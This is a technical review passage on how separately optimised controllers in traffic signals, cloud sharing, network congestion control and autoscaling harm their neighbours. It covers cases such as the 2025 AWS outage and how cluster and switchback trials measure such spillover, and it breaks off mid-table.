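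Controllers can also learn in regional groups. Yazdani, Rezaali and Abdoos (2025), in *Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a junction optimised in isolation can starve its neighbours of traffic or cause spillback. They train closely linked junctions together with a reward that combines local and regional results, then let each junction act on its own. In simulations, this method outperformed rule-based signals and controllers trained fully separately across a wide range of traffic levels.

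### Separate controllers that work well together

The strongest evidence on controllers that learn separately comes from *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*. The researchers simulated three junctions along a main road and rewarded each controller only for short queues at its own junction. They then varied the traffic on the main road and the side roads to find when queues started to grow without limit.

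The separate learners kept traffic stable over a much wider range of demand than max-pressure did, although they had trained at only one level. Max-pressure did worst when the main road was busy, because cars there have to pass several signals in a row. A single controller for all three junctions achieved the lowest travel times, but travel times with the separate learners were only slightly longer.

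In the 13-junction test, the researchers copied one trained controller to every junction. When the junctions were 700 metres apart, 57% of cars on the main road passed all 13 without stopping. At a single junction, 93% got through without stopping. If the junctions did not affect one another, we would expect about 39% (0.93¹³) to pass all 13 without stopping. The controllers exchanged no data, but they seem to have created a "green wave", in which each group of cars meets one green light after another.

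The test conditions were favourable. All cars went straight on, main-road traffic ran in only one direction, and each side road carried 100 cars an hour in each direction, compared with 800 on the main road. The junctions were 700 metres apart, which left plenty of room for queues. Spillback is more likely on short city blocks with turning traffic.

### When the whole network is congested

Laval and Zhou (2020) argue in *Congested Urban Networks Tend to be Insensitive to Signal Settings* that signals have little effect on total flow in very heavy traffic. They simulated city grids with rules that gave green to the longest queue, to the shortest queue or at random. Once traffic reached roughly 70% of the density of a complete jam, all three rules produced the same total flow. In about two thirds of the grid types, random signals already did as well as the longest-queue rule in moderate congestion.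 The choice of rule mattered least where blocks were short compared with the length of the green phase, which is also where spillback is most likely.

This makes it hard for controllers to learn in congested traffic, because every action leads to about the same reward. Laval and Zhou's controllers got worse when they trained in heavy congestion, and at the highest densities they learned to serve the shortest queue. Laval and Zhou recommended training only in free-flowing traffic. In later work, however, the separate learners on the three-junction road learned effective policies even though they trained close to the limit of what max-pressure could handle.

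In most of Laval and Zhou's simulations, drivers have no destination and turn at random. If the road ahead is full, they may choose another direction. This spreads congestion evenly and prevents the gridlock that a single full road can cause. The finding held in further tests in which drivers had destinations and changed their routes less readily.

Total flow can stay the same or even rise while some streets do badly. When at most 30% of drivers turned at each junction, the shortest-queue rule sometimes produced the highest total flow in congestion. It did this by leaving the signals on some north–south streets permanently green and those on all east–west streets permanently red. In some grids, the learned controllers also raised total flow by stopping all traffic in one direction, which Laval and Zhou call impractical.

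If signals can do little once a district is jammed, they may be more useful for preventing the jam. Al Asif and colleagues describe perimeter control, which shortens the green for cars entering a busy district to keep the number of cars inside near the level that gives the highest flow. Cars wait on the surrounding streets instead, and a measure of flow inside the district does not include that delay.

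### How drivers' choice of route can undo an improvement

If a signal makes one route faster, some drivers switch to it, and the traffic no longer matches what the engineer planned for. In 1979, M. J. Smith showed that a locally sensible signal policy can reduce a network's capacity once drivers choose new routes. *Blue Phase* (2018), a study of signals for mixed human-driven and automated traffic, credits Smith with starting research on this effect.

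The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) works through a similar case. Every minute, 35 drivers choose between two routes that meet at a signal. During green, the narrow approach lets through 30 cars a minute and the wide one 60. At first, the narrow approach has 48 seconds of green in every minute and the wide one 12. Both routes take 2.1 minutes, but the narrow approach uses 98.2% of its capacity and the wide one 95.3%.

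An engineer tries to even this out by giving the narrow approach slightly more green time. That route becomes faster, so drivers switch to it until both routes take equally long again. The narrow approach is now fuller than before, and the engineer repeats the adjustment. The junction's capacity in the table is calculated from the green times and the rates above.

| Number of retimings | Green for narrow approach | Junction capacity per minute | Travel time |
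|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 s | 36.00 cars | 2.1 min |
| 5 | 49.1 s | 35.45 cars | 3.1 min |
| 10 | 49.5 s | 35.25 cars | 5.1 min |
| 20 | 49.88 s | 35.06 cars | 16.6 min |
| 50 | 49.998 s | 35.00 cars | 855.9 min |

Each second of green moved from the wide approach to the narrow one adds capacity for half a car per minute and removes capacity for one. The junction's total capacity falls until it barely matches demand, and the delay grows without limit. If the engineer had given each approach 30 seconds of green, the junction could have served 45 cars a minute, provided enough drivers switched to the wide approach.

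No real commuter would wait 14 hours, and many would travel at another time or not at all. The calculation also assumes that demand is close to capacity from the start and that drivers settle into a new pattern after each change. But it shows how a series of adjustments can slow everyone down even when each one looks right for the traffic at the time.

A single retiming can also shorten waits. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026) studies signals in Denver whose settings influence the next day's traffic. Retiming them once with Webster's method, a standard formula that sets signal times from the traffic at each junction, reduced the average wait from 249 to 229 seconds at the original level of demand and from 340 to 291 seconds in heavy traffic. But the comparison used the same demand for every method, so it leaves out any drivers who would have changed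 their route because of the new timings.

### Delays on side streets

An adaptive signal can speed up a main road by making drivers on side streets wait longer. Suppose 1,000 drivers on the main road each save 20 seconds, and 200 drivers on side streets each lose 60. The total saving is 20,000 seconds and the total loss is 12,000, so the average driver gains about 7 seconds. A survey of the main road alone would show a gain of 20 seconds and miss the loss on the side streets.

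Al Asif and colleagues simulated a version of max-pressure that adds a bonus for keeping groups of cars moving along a chosen main road. It reduced delays on that road, but a stronger bonus generally made traffic worse in the conflicting directions. Ordinary max-pressure can also neglect a quiet side street, because a few waiting cars create little pressure. Koohy and colleagues see the same risk in rewards based only on queue length, and think this is why a reward that multiplies queue length by the longest wait worked better in heavy traffic.

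Engineers can limit the harm by guaranteeing every direction a minimum green or a maximum time between greens. In one simulation in the review, a maximum time between greens prevented the longest waits on quiet approaches and still caused less delay than a fixed signal order. However, max-pressure generally moves traffic most efficiently without such limits, when it can give any direction a green at any time.

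The review gives no separate field results for side streets. Mercader and colleagues tested a version of max-pressure based on travel times, which reduced travel time by 4% compared with well-tuned fixed timings. Dixit and colleagues used delay data from drivers' phones and online maps to control seven junctions in India and Indonesia, and delays on the approaches generally fell compared with fixed timings. Their controller divided green time according to the delay on each approach, which gives side streets some protection, but it did not account for congestion on the roads ahead. A later section covers how to design a trial that would detect harm to neighbouring streets.

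## How do programs that share a cloud slow each other down?

Cloud providers rent computing power to many customers, or tenants, at once. Each tenant's programs usually run in their own virtual machine, which separates them from other tenants' data and software, but several virtual machines can run on one physical server and compete for its hardware. Most of the controllers that divide this hardware follow fixed rules, though researchers have trained others with machine learning.

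### What tenants share

Two virtual machines may use different processor cores but the same cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. If one program fills the cache, its neighbour has to fetch data from the slower main memory again. Programs also share the connection to main memory, disks and network links, all of which have limited capacity. A server that reaches its power limit slows its processors, which can affect tenants whose own power use hasn't changed. Even tenants on separate servers depend on the same control services, such as the one that starts new machines.

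Suppose two tenants use a storage device that can handle 1,000 requests a second. If requests arrive at random and vary randomly in size, the average time to complete one, in seconds, is 1 ÷ (capacity − demand). When each tenant sends 400 requests a second, the average is 1/200 of a second, or 5 milliseconds. If the first tenant increases its rate to 550, the average rises to 1/50 of a second, or 20 milliseconds. The second tenant's requests take four times as long, although it sends no more than before. The first tenant's requests slow down equally, but it completes 38% more of them each second.

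Interference also makes a controller's job harder. *Agar* (2026), a system that predicts how an application will respond to changes, ran its autoscaler on a dedicated server and on shared ones. Brief interference made processor use vary more for the same workload, while lasting interference changed the normal level of use.

### How a sender finds free capacity

A program that sends data over a network usually doesn't know how much capacity is free, so it infers this from the receiver's confirmations of each packet. When programs together send more than a link can carry, packets wait in a buffer and confirmations take longer. Once the buffer is full, the link drops packets, and their confirmations never arrive. A sender can react to the delay, the losses or both.

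CUBIC, the default rule in Linux, raises a sender's rate until a packet is lost, then cuts it sharply. A simpler rule of this kind shows why senders that behave alike end up with equal shares. Suppose two senders use a link of 100 megabits a second, one at 80 and the other at 20. After a loss, both halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Both then add 25, which brings them to 65 and 35. The gap between them halves each round, so the next round brings them to 57.5 and 42.5.

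Now suppose the first sender cuts its rate by only 10% after a loss, while the second still halves its rate. Both still regain the same amount between losses, so the shares settle where both cuts are equally large in megabits. This happens when the first sender has five times the rate of the second, or about 83 megabits against 17. The more cautious sender gets the smaller share, even though neither rule refers to the other sender.

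*BBR Congestion Control* (Jacobson, 2022) describes BBR, a rule developed at Google that builds a model of the network path from recent delivery rates, round-trip times and losses. BBR uses this model to set how fast it sends and how much unconfirmed data it allows on the path. People wrote the rule by hand, although it adapts to measurements.

In an early test with a large buffer, one BBR sender took 40% of a link and one CUBIC sender took 60%, which seemed fair to CUBIC. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling BBR's Interactions With Loss-Based Congestion Control*, tested a single BBR sender against more CUBIC senders in a laboratory network. The BBR sender still converged to about 40%. With 16 CUBIC senders, that leaves each of them 3.75%, whereas an equal split among all 17 senders would give each 5.9%.

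APNIC's research summary *Modelling BBR's interactions with loss-based congestion control* (2020) explains that BBR's limit on unconfirmed data determines its speed when it has competitors. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) notes that BBR's share depends on the link, the buffer and the number of BBR senders, but not on the number of CUBIC senders. A test with one sender of each kind would therefore not show that BBR keeps the same share as CUBIC senders are added.

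These results apply to the first version of BBR. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) tested version 3 in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* by running real network software over emulated links. Against one CUBIC sender, BBR took most of the capacity when the buffer was small or medium-sized, but the split was more even when the buffer was large and the round-trip time was long. Against several CUBIC senders, BBR got two to three times their average rate with the smaller buffers and a larger multiple with the large one.

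### Learned senders that compete with ordinary ones

Aurora, an early learned rate controller, used reinforcement learning to decide how to change its sending rate. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, gave it this reward:

10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

Throughput is measured in packets per second, latency in seconds, and loss as the share of packets that the receiver does not confirm. Suppose Aurora takes 20 packets per second from another sender, adding 0.05 seconds of latency and 2 percentage points of loss. Its reward gains 200 for the throughput and loses 50 for the latency and 40 for the loss, a net increase of 110. The reward rises even though the link carries no more data than before, because the formula does not include the other sender's lost throughput.

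Jay and colleagues trained Aurora with only one sender on the link and warned that it might treat other senders unfairly. They thought that training it against ordinary traffic could make the problem worse, because Aurora might learn to cause packet losses so that its competitors would slow down. They did not observe this behaviour.

Later tests confirmed that Aurora could be unfair. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran several Aurora senders on an 80-megabit link and found that one left no capacity for the others. In *Fair-Aurora*, a course project, Mbrice and Liu (2026) retrained Aurora and simulated it against CUBIC. They also tried three changes to Aurora's training. The table gives average rates in megabits per second.

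| Version of Aurora | Aurora's rate | CUBIC's rate | CUBIC's loss compared with running alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.03 | 0.32 | 24% |
| Penalty for exceeding a fair share | 3.24 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Extra inputs about competitors | 3.17 | 0.28 | 28% |
| Larger penalty for lost packets | 2.35 | 0.45 | 12% |

The original Aurora was more than nine times as fast as CUBIC, but CUBIC was only about a quarter slower than when it ran alone, so much of the gap probably existed without competition. The simulated training links dropped up to 5% of packets at random. If the test links did too, those losses would have slowed CUBIC.

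The penalty for exceeding a fair share was meant to make Aurora leave more bandwidth for other senders, but it slowed CUBIC. Mbrice and Liu had tuned the penalty in tests against another Aurora. A larger penalty for lost packets raised CUBIC's throughput by only 0.13 megabits a second and lowered Aurora's by 0.68, so the total fell by about 16%. When both senders ran Aurora, total throughput hardly changed, but an unmodified pair shared bandwidth more evenly than any pair with one modified sender. Mbrice and Liu trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

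### Putting fairness into the reward

Liao and colleagues' controller, Astraea, trains several senders together. Its reward rises with their total throughput and falls with delay, loss, unstable rates and unequal shares. The term for unequal shares is the standard deviation of the senders' average rates, divided by their total rate. If two senders have 60 and 40 megabits a second, the standard deviation is 10 and the term is 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1. If their rates are equal, the term is zero. The senders need one another's data only during training.

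Mazilu and colleagues compared Astraea with two other learned controllers, Orca and Sage. Orca combines CUBIC with reinforcement learning and has no fairness term in its reward. Sage was trained on recordings of existing rules, and its reward depends partly on how fairly a rule shares with CUBIC. The table shows how each learned controller shared a 100-megabit link with one CUBIC sender. The small buffer held a fifth of the data needed to fill the path, and the large one held four times that amount.

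| Controller | Small buffer | Large buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Orca | Orca takes most of the link | CUBIC usually gets more |
| Sage | Results vary widely, with Sage often ahead | CUBIC takes most of the link |
| Astraea | Fairly even in most tests | CUBIC takes most of the link, sometimes nearly all |

When several CUBIC senders joined a link with a small buffer, Orca sent almost 100 times as fast as their average and Astraea at least 10 times as fast. Astraea's fairness term only compares Astraea senders with one another, so it does not guarantee that they treat CUBIC fairly. With a large buffer, Astraea was slower than CUBIC, because CUBIC keeps sending until the buffer is full and Astraea slows down to avoid the delay that its reward penalises.

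Astraea could still be fast with fairness included in its reward. On real intercontinental connections with one test sender at a time, Liao and colleagues measured 732 megabits a second for Astraea and 236 for Orca. But when Mazilu and colleagues changed the link's capacity and delay every 10 seconds, Astraea used less than half of the available capacity, and CUBIC did best. Orca also did badly, so fairness is probably not the reason. Both controllers treat the lowest delay they have measured as normal, so they respond to a longer path as if it were congestion.

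Astraea was also less fair on links outside its training range. *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury* (Tian, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Astraea's senders shared a link evenly at 100 megabits a second but not at 350. A sender has to know its own rate to give way to slower senders, but on a faster link that rate may be unlike any in its training data. When Tian and colleagues removed the rate from Astraea's inputs, the senders could barely learn to settle.

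Their alternative, Jury, leaves fairness out of the learned model. The model's only inputs are changes in delay and loss, so it should give all senders on a link the same range of possible rate changes. A fixed formula then sets each sender's change within that range, based on its estimated share of the link. If the range is from −2% to +4%, a sender with a large share might slow down by 1% while one with a small share speeds up by 3%. Tian and colleagues report good fairness across many kinds of emulated and real networks.

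Language models can also set the rate at which programs send data. In *CCA Reimagined* (2026), three senders using one such design repeatedly sent too much data, lost packets and slowed down sharply. Their long-term average rates were similar, but the rates never settled. With a more general design, the rates were uneven at first and then became nearly equal.

A cloud provider can use fair queueing to help protect tenants from aggressive senders. The link keeps a separate queue for each sender and serves the queues in turn, so an aggressive sender mainly fills its own queue. Mazilu and colleagues report that Astraea's published test settings had fair queueing switched on, which may explain why Astraea's original results looked better than theirs.

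### Automatic scaling as a race for capacity

An autoscaler adds copies of a program when demand rises and removes them when it falls. This feedback loop has a delay because a new copy takes time to start. Suppose a simple autoscaler checks a service every 15 seconds and adds one copy whenever it finds an overload. If a copy takes a minute to start, the autoscaler will request four before the first one is running. If the service needed only one more, the other three take up capacity that other tenants could use.

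Huang (2026), in *InferScale*, tested what happens when autoscalers compete on a real cloud cluster running Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. Three tenants (gold, silver and bronze) ran a synthetic service on about 10.5 processor cores. Each had its own standard autoscaler, which followed a fixed rule based on queue length. Huang then repeated the test with InferScale, which forecasts demand with a simple formula and prioritises the gold tenant. The table shows how often each tenant met its response-time target, in per cent.

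| Run | Gold, standard | Silver, standard | Bronze, standard | Gold, InferScale | Silver, InferScale | Bronze, InferScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 97.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 61.8 | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 99.9 | 73.3 |
| 5 | 90.5 | 53.3 | 100 | 99.1 | 46.7 | 100 |

With the standard autoscalers, whichever tenant scaled first could take most of the free capacity, so the tenant that suffered changed from run to run even though demand and capacity were the same. InferScale protected the gold tenant every time, but the silver tenant's worst result was slightly lower than with the standard autoscalers. Typical response times also rose for silver and bronze.

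In a separate test with a real image-recognition model and only one tenant, InferScale met the target 65% of the time during a surge in demand, compared with 48% for the standard autoscaler. But it ran an average of 5.5 copies instead of 2.1. On a busy cluster, some of that capacity would have to come from other tenants.

Few tests of learned autoscalers measure how much programs sharing a cloud slow each other down. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Elastic Cloud Resource Scaling* (2025) reports that its learned controllers kept tenants well isolated, with scores of up to 0.95, but it is hard to tell from the highest score how the worst-off tenant fared. *LaissezCloud* (2026), which tests a system for reallocating cloud resources, uses a more informative measure. It divides each tenant's performance on the shared cluster by its performance when running there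 alone, and reports the distribution across tenants.

### Retries and failures that sustain themselves

Programs commonly repeat a request if they get no answer within a set time. This is sensible for each program, since a second attempt often succeeds, but it adds work when the service is least able to handle it.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. A short fault makes every request fail, and clients retry each one three times. The service then receives four attempts per request, or 3,200 a second.

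When the fault ends, the service can again handle 1,000 attempts a second, which should be enough for 800 requests. But it now has a long queue. If 5,000 attempts are waiting, a new one takes five seconds to reach the front. By then, clients that wait only one second have given up, so the service spends all its time on answers that arrive too late. The clients keep retrying, and the service stays overloaded.

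*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines a metastable failure as a temporary failure whose effects continue after its cause has gone. It needs a trigger and a feedback loop that sustains the problem. Researchers usually distinguish four types, because the trigger and the loop can each either add load or reduce capacity (*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, 2026). In the example, the trigger is the fault, which reduces capacity, and the loop is the retries, which add load.

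Metastable failures are rare but can be large. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises a 2022 survey of 22 cases at 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft's Azure. Retries helped sustain more than half of these failures. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade were metastable.

One way engineers can break the loop is with a retry budget, which limits retries to a fraction of normal requests. With a budget of 10%, the service in the example receives at most 880 attempts a second and can work through its backlog at 120 a second. After about 33 seconds, the queue is down to 1,000, and answers begin to arrive in time. However, some requests fail that would have succeeded with another attempt.

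With load shedding, the service immediately rejects requests it cannot answer in time. Suppose it keeps its queue short, accepts 1,000 of the 3,200 attempts and rejects the rest using almost no capacity. About 31% of attempts now succeed, so fewer clients need to retry. Recalculated after each round, the load falls to about 1,990 attempts a second, then 1,490, 1,180 and 940, which is below capacity.

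Quotas protect tenants from one another's retries. Suppose 500 of the 800 requests come from one tenant and 300 from another, and a fault in the first tenant's software makes only its own requests fail. Retries raise that tenant's load to 2,000 attempts a second, which overloads the service for both. If the provider limits the first tenant to 600 attempts a second and the second to 400, the second tenant still gets all its requests answered.

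### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how automatic systems disrupted one another during a large outage in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. These systems were ordinary automation, and the summary mentions no learned controllers.

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. One program at AWS regularly writes plans for these addresses, and three independent copies of a second program carry out the plans. AWS runs three copies so that the work can continue if one fails.

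Shortly before midnight, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan to DynamoDB's main address, another copy had installed a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan. The other copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which removed all the addresses for DynamoDB in the region. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to restore the addresses. They finished at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure began.

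But customers still could not start new virtual machines. A management system can place new machines on a physical server only if it holds a current lease, a kind of temporary registration, for that server. Many leases had expired during the database failure. The system tried to renew them all, but this took so long that attempts timed out and the system queued new ones. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". At 4:14, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the system to clear the queues. By 5:28, the system again held a lease for every server.

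A third problem followed in the load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines. New machines went into service before their network settings had reached them, so automatic health checks alternately failed and passed. The checks removed healthy machines and then put them back. This extra work slowed the checking system, which triggered automatic failovers that took even more capacity out of service. Some applications no longer had enough machines for their traffic. At 9:36, engineers switched off the automatic failovers, and the healthy machines returned to service. The whole outage lasted about 14 and a half hours.

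Only part of this fits the pattern of local optimisation. The DNS failure was a coordination error between programs with the same goal, similar to two xApps overwriting each other's settings. The lease failure fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued for three hours after the database had recovered. The health checks are the closest example of harm from a local metric. They assessed each machine by its own test result, and the failover did not account for whether the remaining machines could carry the traffic.

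AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the error. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover, and a better way to restrict incoming work when queues grow long.

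## How can harm to neighbours be measured?

An operator who tests a new controller at one site and measures only that site can mistake a harmful change for an improvement. In the two-controller example, both controllers start with an effort of 2. If one moves to 5, its own result rises by 9 and its neighbour's falls by 18. If both move to 5, both results fall by 9. An operator who measures only the test site sees the gain of 9, and so has good reason to install the change everywhere.

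### Why ordinary trials mislead

Companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test. They give the new version to a random group of users or devices and compare it with a control group that keeps the old one. The comparison is only fair if the two groups don't affect each other. Suppose an operator has many pairs like the one above and switches one controller in each pair to the new setting, leaving its neighbour as the control. The switched controllers average 13 and their neighbours average −14, so the new setting looks 27 points better, but 18 of those points come from harm to the control group.

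*Policy effect evaluation under counterfactual neighborhood interventions in the presence of spillover* (2023) warns of the same mistake in studies of public policy. Researchers often compare a region with its neighbours because their populations are similar, but a new law may also change what people do across the border.

Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, use two further quantities to separate the parts. The total effect is the difference in results between everyone having the new version and nobody having it. The spillover is the change in the control group's result when others have the new version.

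| Quantity | Calculation for the pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A/B difference | 13 − (−14) | +27 |
| Spillover | −14 − 4 | −18 |
| Total effect | −5 − 4 | −9 |

In a laboratory experiment by Spang and colleagues, ten applications shared a link, and each used one or two connections. In every mix, the applications with two connections got twice the throughput of those with one, so an A/B test would have favoured adding a second connection. But when all ten had two, throughput was the same as when all had one, and the share of data they had to resend tripled. A/B tests can also make a good change look bad. Connections that spaced their packets evenly got half the throughput of those that did not, but when all ten spaced their packets, throughput was the same as when none did, and they resent much less data.

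The researchers then ran a field test with Netflix on two links to the same internet provider, which carried similar traffic and were congested at peak hours. A fixed rule capped the data rate of video streams for 95% of sessions on the first link and 5% on the second. Within each link, capped sessions had about 5% lower throughput than uncapped ones, so an A/B test on either link would have suggested that the cap made congestion worse. But capped sessions on the first link had 12% higher throughput than uncapped sessions on the second. The few uncapped sessions on the first link gained 16%, because capping the others left more room for them.

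The neighbours benefited in this case, but the same comparison would reveal harm if there were any. Such a comparison is rarely possible. Netflix had thousands of such links, and only these two were suitable.

### Switching whole clusters

An operator can avoid much of the problem by dividing the network into clusters and giving every controller in a cluster the same version. Most neighbours then run the same version, so comparing clusters gives a result closer to the total effect. Leaving a few controllers on the old version in each cluster that switches to the new one, as in the Netflix test, also lets the operator measure the spillover.

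Clusters still affect each other at their borders. Suppose 900 junctions form a square grid and each affects only the junctions next to it. In a 3 by 3 cluster, only the middle junction has all its neighbours inside the cluster, compared with 64 of the 100 junctions in a 10 by 10 cluster. But the grid divides into 100 of the small clusters and only 9 of the large ones, and with 9 clusters a few unusual districts can determine the result. *Cluster-Randomized Trials with Cross-Cluster Interference* (2023) derives the best cluster size from how quickly effects fade with distance, so the operator has to estimate that rate before the trial.

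Switching a whole cluster also puts more customers at risk if the new controller is bad. Operators usually limit this risk by introducing changes gradually, and Spang and colleagues suggest using these rollouts to measure spillover. If results at sites still using the old controller change as more of their neighbours switch, the new controller may be affecting them. However, an operator who sees poor early results will probably stop the rollout, even if the change would have worked well once every site had it.

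### Alternating over time

In a switchback trial, the whole system switches between the old and the new controller, and the operator chooses at random which one runs in each interval. Neighbours always have the same version, so this also works where the system cannot be divided. US electricity utilities commonly use a simpler form to test programmes that save energy by slightly lowering the supply voltage. According to *Conservation Voltage Reduction and Volt-VAR Optimization*, they often apply the reduction every other day. Because a week has an odd number of days, each weekday then alternates between reduced and normal voltage from one week to the next.

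Switching once is less reliable than alternating daily. Spang and colleagues used their Netflix data to imitate a trial that alternated daily, and its estimates were close to those from the full comparison. When they imitated a single switch between Thursday and Friday, the throughput estimate was biased, probably because people watch differently at weekends.

In 2000, Minnesota's highway department turned off 430 ramp meters, the signals that limit how many cars enter a motorway. The meters were rule-based controllers. *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study* describes measurements from the five weeks before the shutdown and six weeks with the meters off. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* found that drivers waited 2.31 minutes less per vehicle at the ramps without the meters, but that the meters saved time overall once motorway travel was included. The meters would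 have looked harmful if only the ramps had been measured, and measuring only the motorway would have missed the waiting they caused. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *When the ramp metering system on Minneapolis-St. Paul freeways was deactivated* (2002) adds that crashes rose by 26% with the meters off. Traffic on the local streets studied generally stayed the same, although there were reports of increases elsewhere.

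The main weakness of alternating is carryover, when one interval affects the next. Suppose a new signal rule raises the average delay from 60 to 80 seconds, and the operator switches between the old and new rules every six hours. If traffic in the first hour after each switch still reflects the previous rule, the measured averages are 63.3 and 76.7 seconds, and the measured increase is a third too small. Leaving out that hour recovers the full 20-second increase but discards a sixth of the data.

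Hu and Wager (2022) show in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* how much carryover can slow a trial. Without carryover, the error can shrink with the square root of the trial's length, so halving it takes four times as long. With carryover, the error of a standard switchback shrinks at best with the cube root, so halving it takes at least eight times as long. Discarding the data just after each switch almost restores the faster rate. Their proof assumes that the effects of past settings fade at a steady rate, but some failures in shared infrastructure don't fade. For example, retries can sustain an overload after its original cause has gone. If the new controller triggers such a failure, it can continue into the next interval, when the old controller is running, and part of the harm is then wrongly attributed to the old controller.

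*Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes a simulation in which severe carryover could reverse the sign of the result, making a harmful change look beneficial. Spillover between areas did not reverse the sign at any strength tested, but it affected only untreated areas with treated neighbours, while carryover affected every area that had just switched.

Alternating trials also need more data than they seem to. In *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, Liu and Zhong (2026) give the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a fare on 20,000 requests in blocks of 1,000. All requests in a block get the same fare, so the company makes only 20 independent assignments. Their method keeps only stretches with a single fare and drops the start of each. If a fare influences the next 200 requests, the company can use 800 from each block, or 16,000 in total.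 If it influences the next 1,200, each stretch has to cover two blocks. On average, only 5 of the 10 stretches then have the same fare throughout, leaving 4,000 usable requests. Five stretches can receive the two fares in only 32 ways, so even the most extreme result would have at least a 1 in 32 probability of occurring if the fare made no difference.

Liu and Zhong also provide a test for how long carryover lasts. It starts by assuming a short duration and tries longer ones until the data no longer contradict the assumption. The result is a lower limit on the duration, since a small trial may miss weak carryover.

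Operators can combine the two designs by alternating each cluster separately. *Clustered Switchback Designs for Experimentation Under Spatio-temporal Interference* (2023) shows that, with well-chosen clusters and intervals, the squared error of the combined design is roughly the product of the squared errors of the separate designs. The combined design suits systems where effects cross borders and last for some time.

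A city could test adaptive traffic signals by turning them on in each district on randomly chosen days and measuring waiting times on the side streets as well as the main roads. It should also measure queues at the junctions just outside each district, where the signals stay the same. If those queues are longer on days when the district uses the new signals, the new signals are probably shifting delay to those junctions.

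### How far effects reach

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, derive a limit on how strongly distant parts of a network can affect one controller. They consider the total future reward a controller can expect, which depends on current conditions and actions throughout the network. Their exponential-decay condition holds if changing everything more than *k* links away changes this total by at most

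*c* × ρᵏ⁺¹

where *c* is a positive constant and ρ is between 0 and 1. With *c* = 100 and ρ = 0.5, ignoring everything beyond the direct neighbours (*k* = 1) costs at most 25. With *k* = 4 the limit is about 3. A learned controller can therefore train on data from its surroundings alone with little error.

The proof assumes that the next state of each part depends only on itself and its direct neighbours, that each controller acts on local information, and that rewards have an upper limit *r*. It also assumes that the total discounts the future, so that a reward *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is below 1. A change more than *k* links away then needs at least *k* + 1 steps to arrive. Rewards from that step onwards add up to at most *r* × γᵏ⁺¹ ÷ (1 − γ), which is the limit above with ρ = γ and *c* = *r* ÷ (1 − γ).

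Distant effects may therefore count for little merely because they arrive late. A controller that plans far ahead might use γ = 0.99. If *r* = 1, *c* is again 100, but the limit is still 95 at *k* = 4 and takes about 350 links to fall to 3. Qu and colleagues also prove a tighter limit for systems in which the influence of past states fades quickly.

Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, removed the discounting. This suits infrastructure better, because a traffic jam tomorrow matters as much as one today. Effects then no longer fade automatically, but they prove that effects still fade if the influences on each part add up to less than 1. An influence is the most that one part's current state can change the probabilities of its own or another part's next state. If a junction has an influence of 0.3 on itself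 and each of its four neighbours has an influence of 0.1 on it, the sum is 0.7 and the effects fade. If each neighbour's influence is 0.2, the sum is 1.1 and the theorem gives no guarantee, although the effects may fade anyway.

Even where the condition holds, it limits the effect on one controller, not the total harm. If each part of a network leads to three new ones and ρ = 0.5, then with each further link the number of parts at that distance triples while the limit for each part halves. The limit on their combined harm therefore grows by half with each link.

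Grid frequency is an exception. Voltage disturbances are mostly local, but all generators on a connected grid run at almost the same frequency. When a large data centre disconnects, the frequency changes for all of them within seconds, however far away they are. Every site is in effect a direct neighbour of every other, so there are no sites beyond *k* = 1 to ignore. The condition without discounting can fail too, because the influences of 1,000 devices add up to 1 even if each is only 0.001.

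A common electricity price links everyone in the same way. If one large battery adds 0.01 pence to the bills of 10,000 homes, it costs them £1 in total, but no household would notice. Clusters don't help when all of them face the same price, so the operator has to alternate over time or compare separate grids or price zones.

### Predicting whether control loops will fight

Engineers can check for some conflicts before they switch on the controllers. Each relative gain in the relative gain array is an action's effect on its own target with the other controllers off, divided by its effect with them on and holding their own targets steady. A value of 1 means the other controllers make no difference, and a negative value means they reverse the effect.

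*Numbers Beat Words* (Shu, Chen and Li, 2026) applies the array to a simulated system of four water tanks and two pumps, whose controllers must keep the two lower tanks at set levels. The table shows how far each level eventually rises when a pump's voltage increases by one volt.

| | Lower tank 1 | Lower tank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pump 1 | 5 mm | 29 mm |
| Pump 2 | 24 mm | 8 mm |

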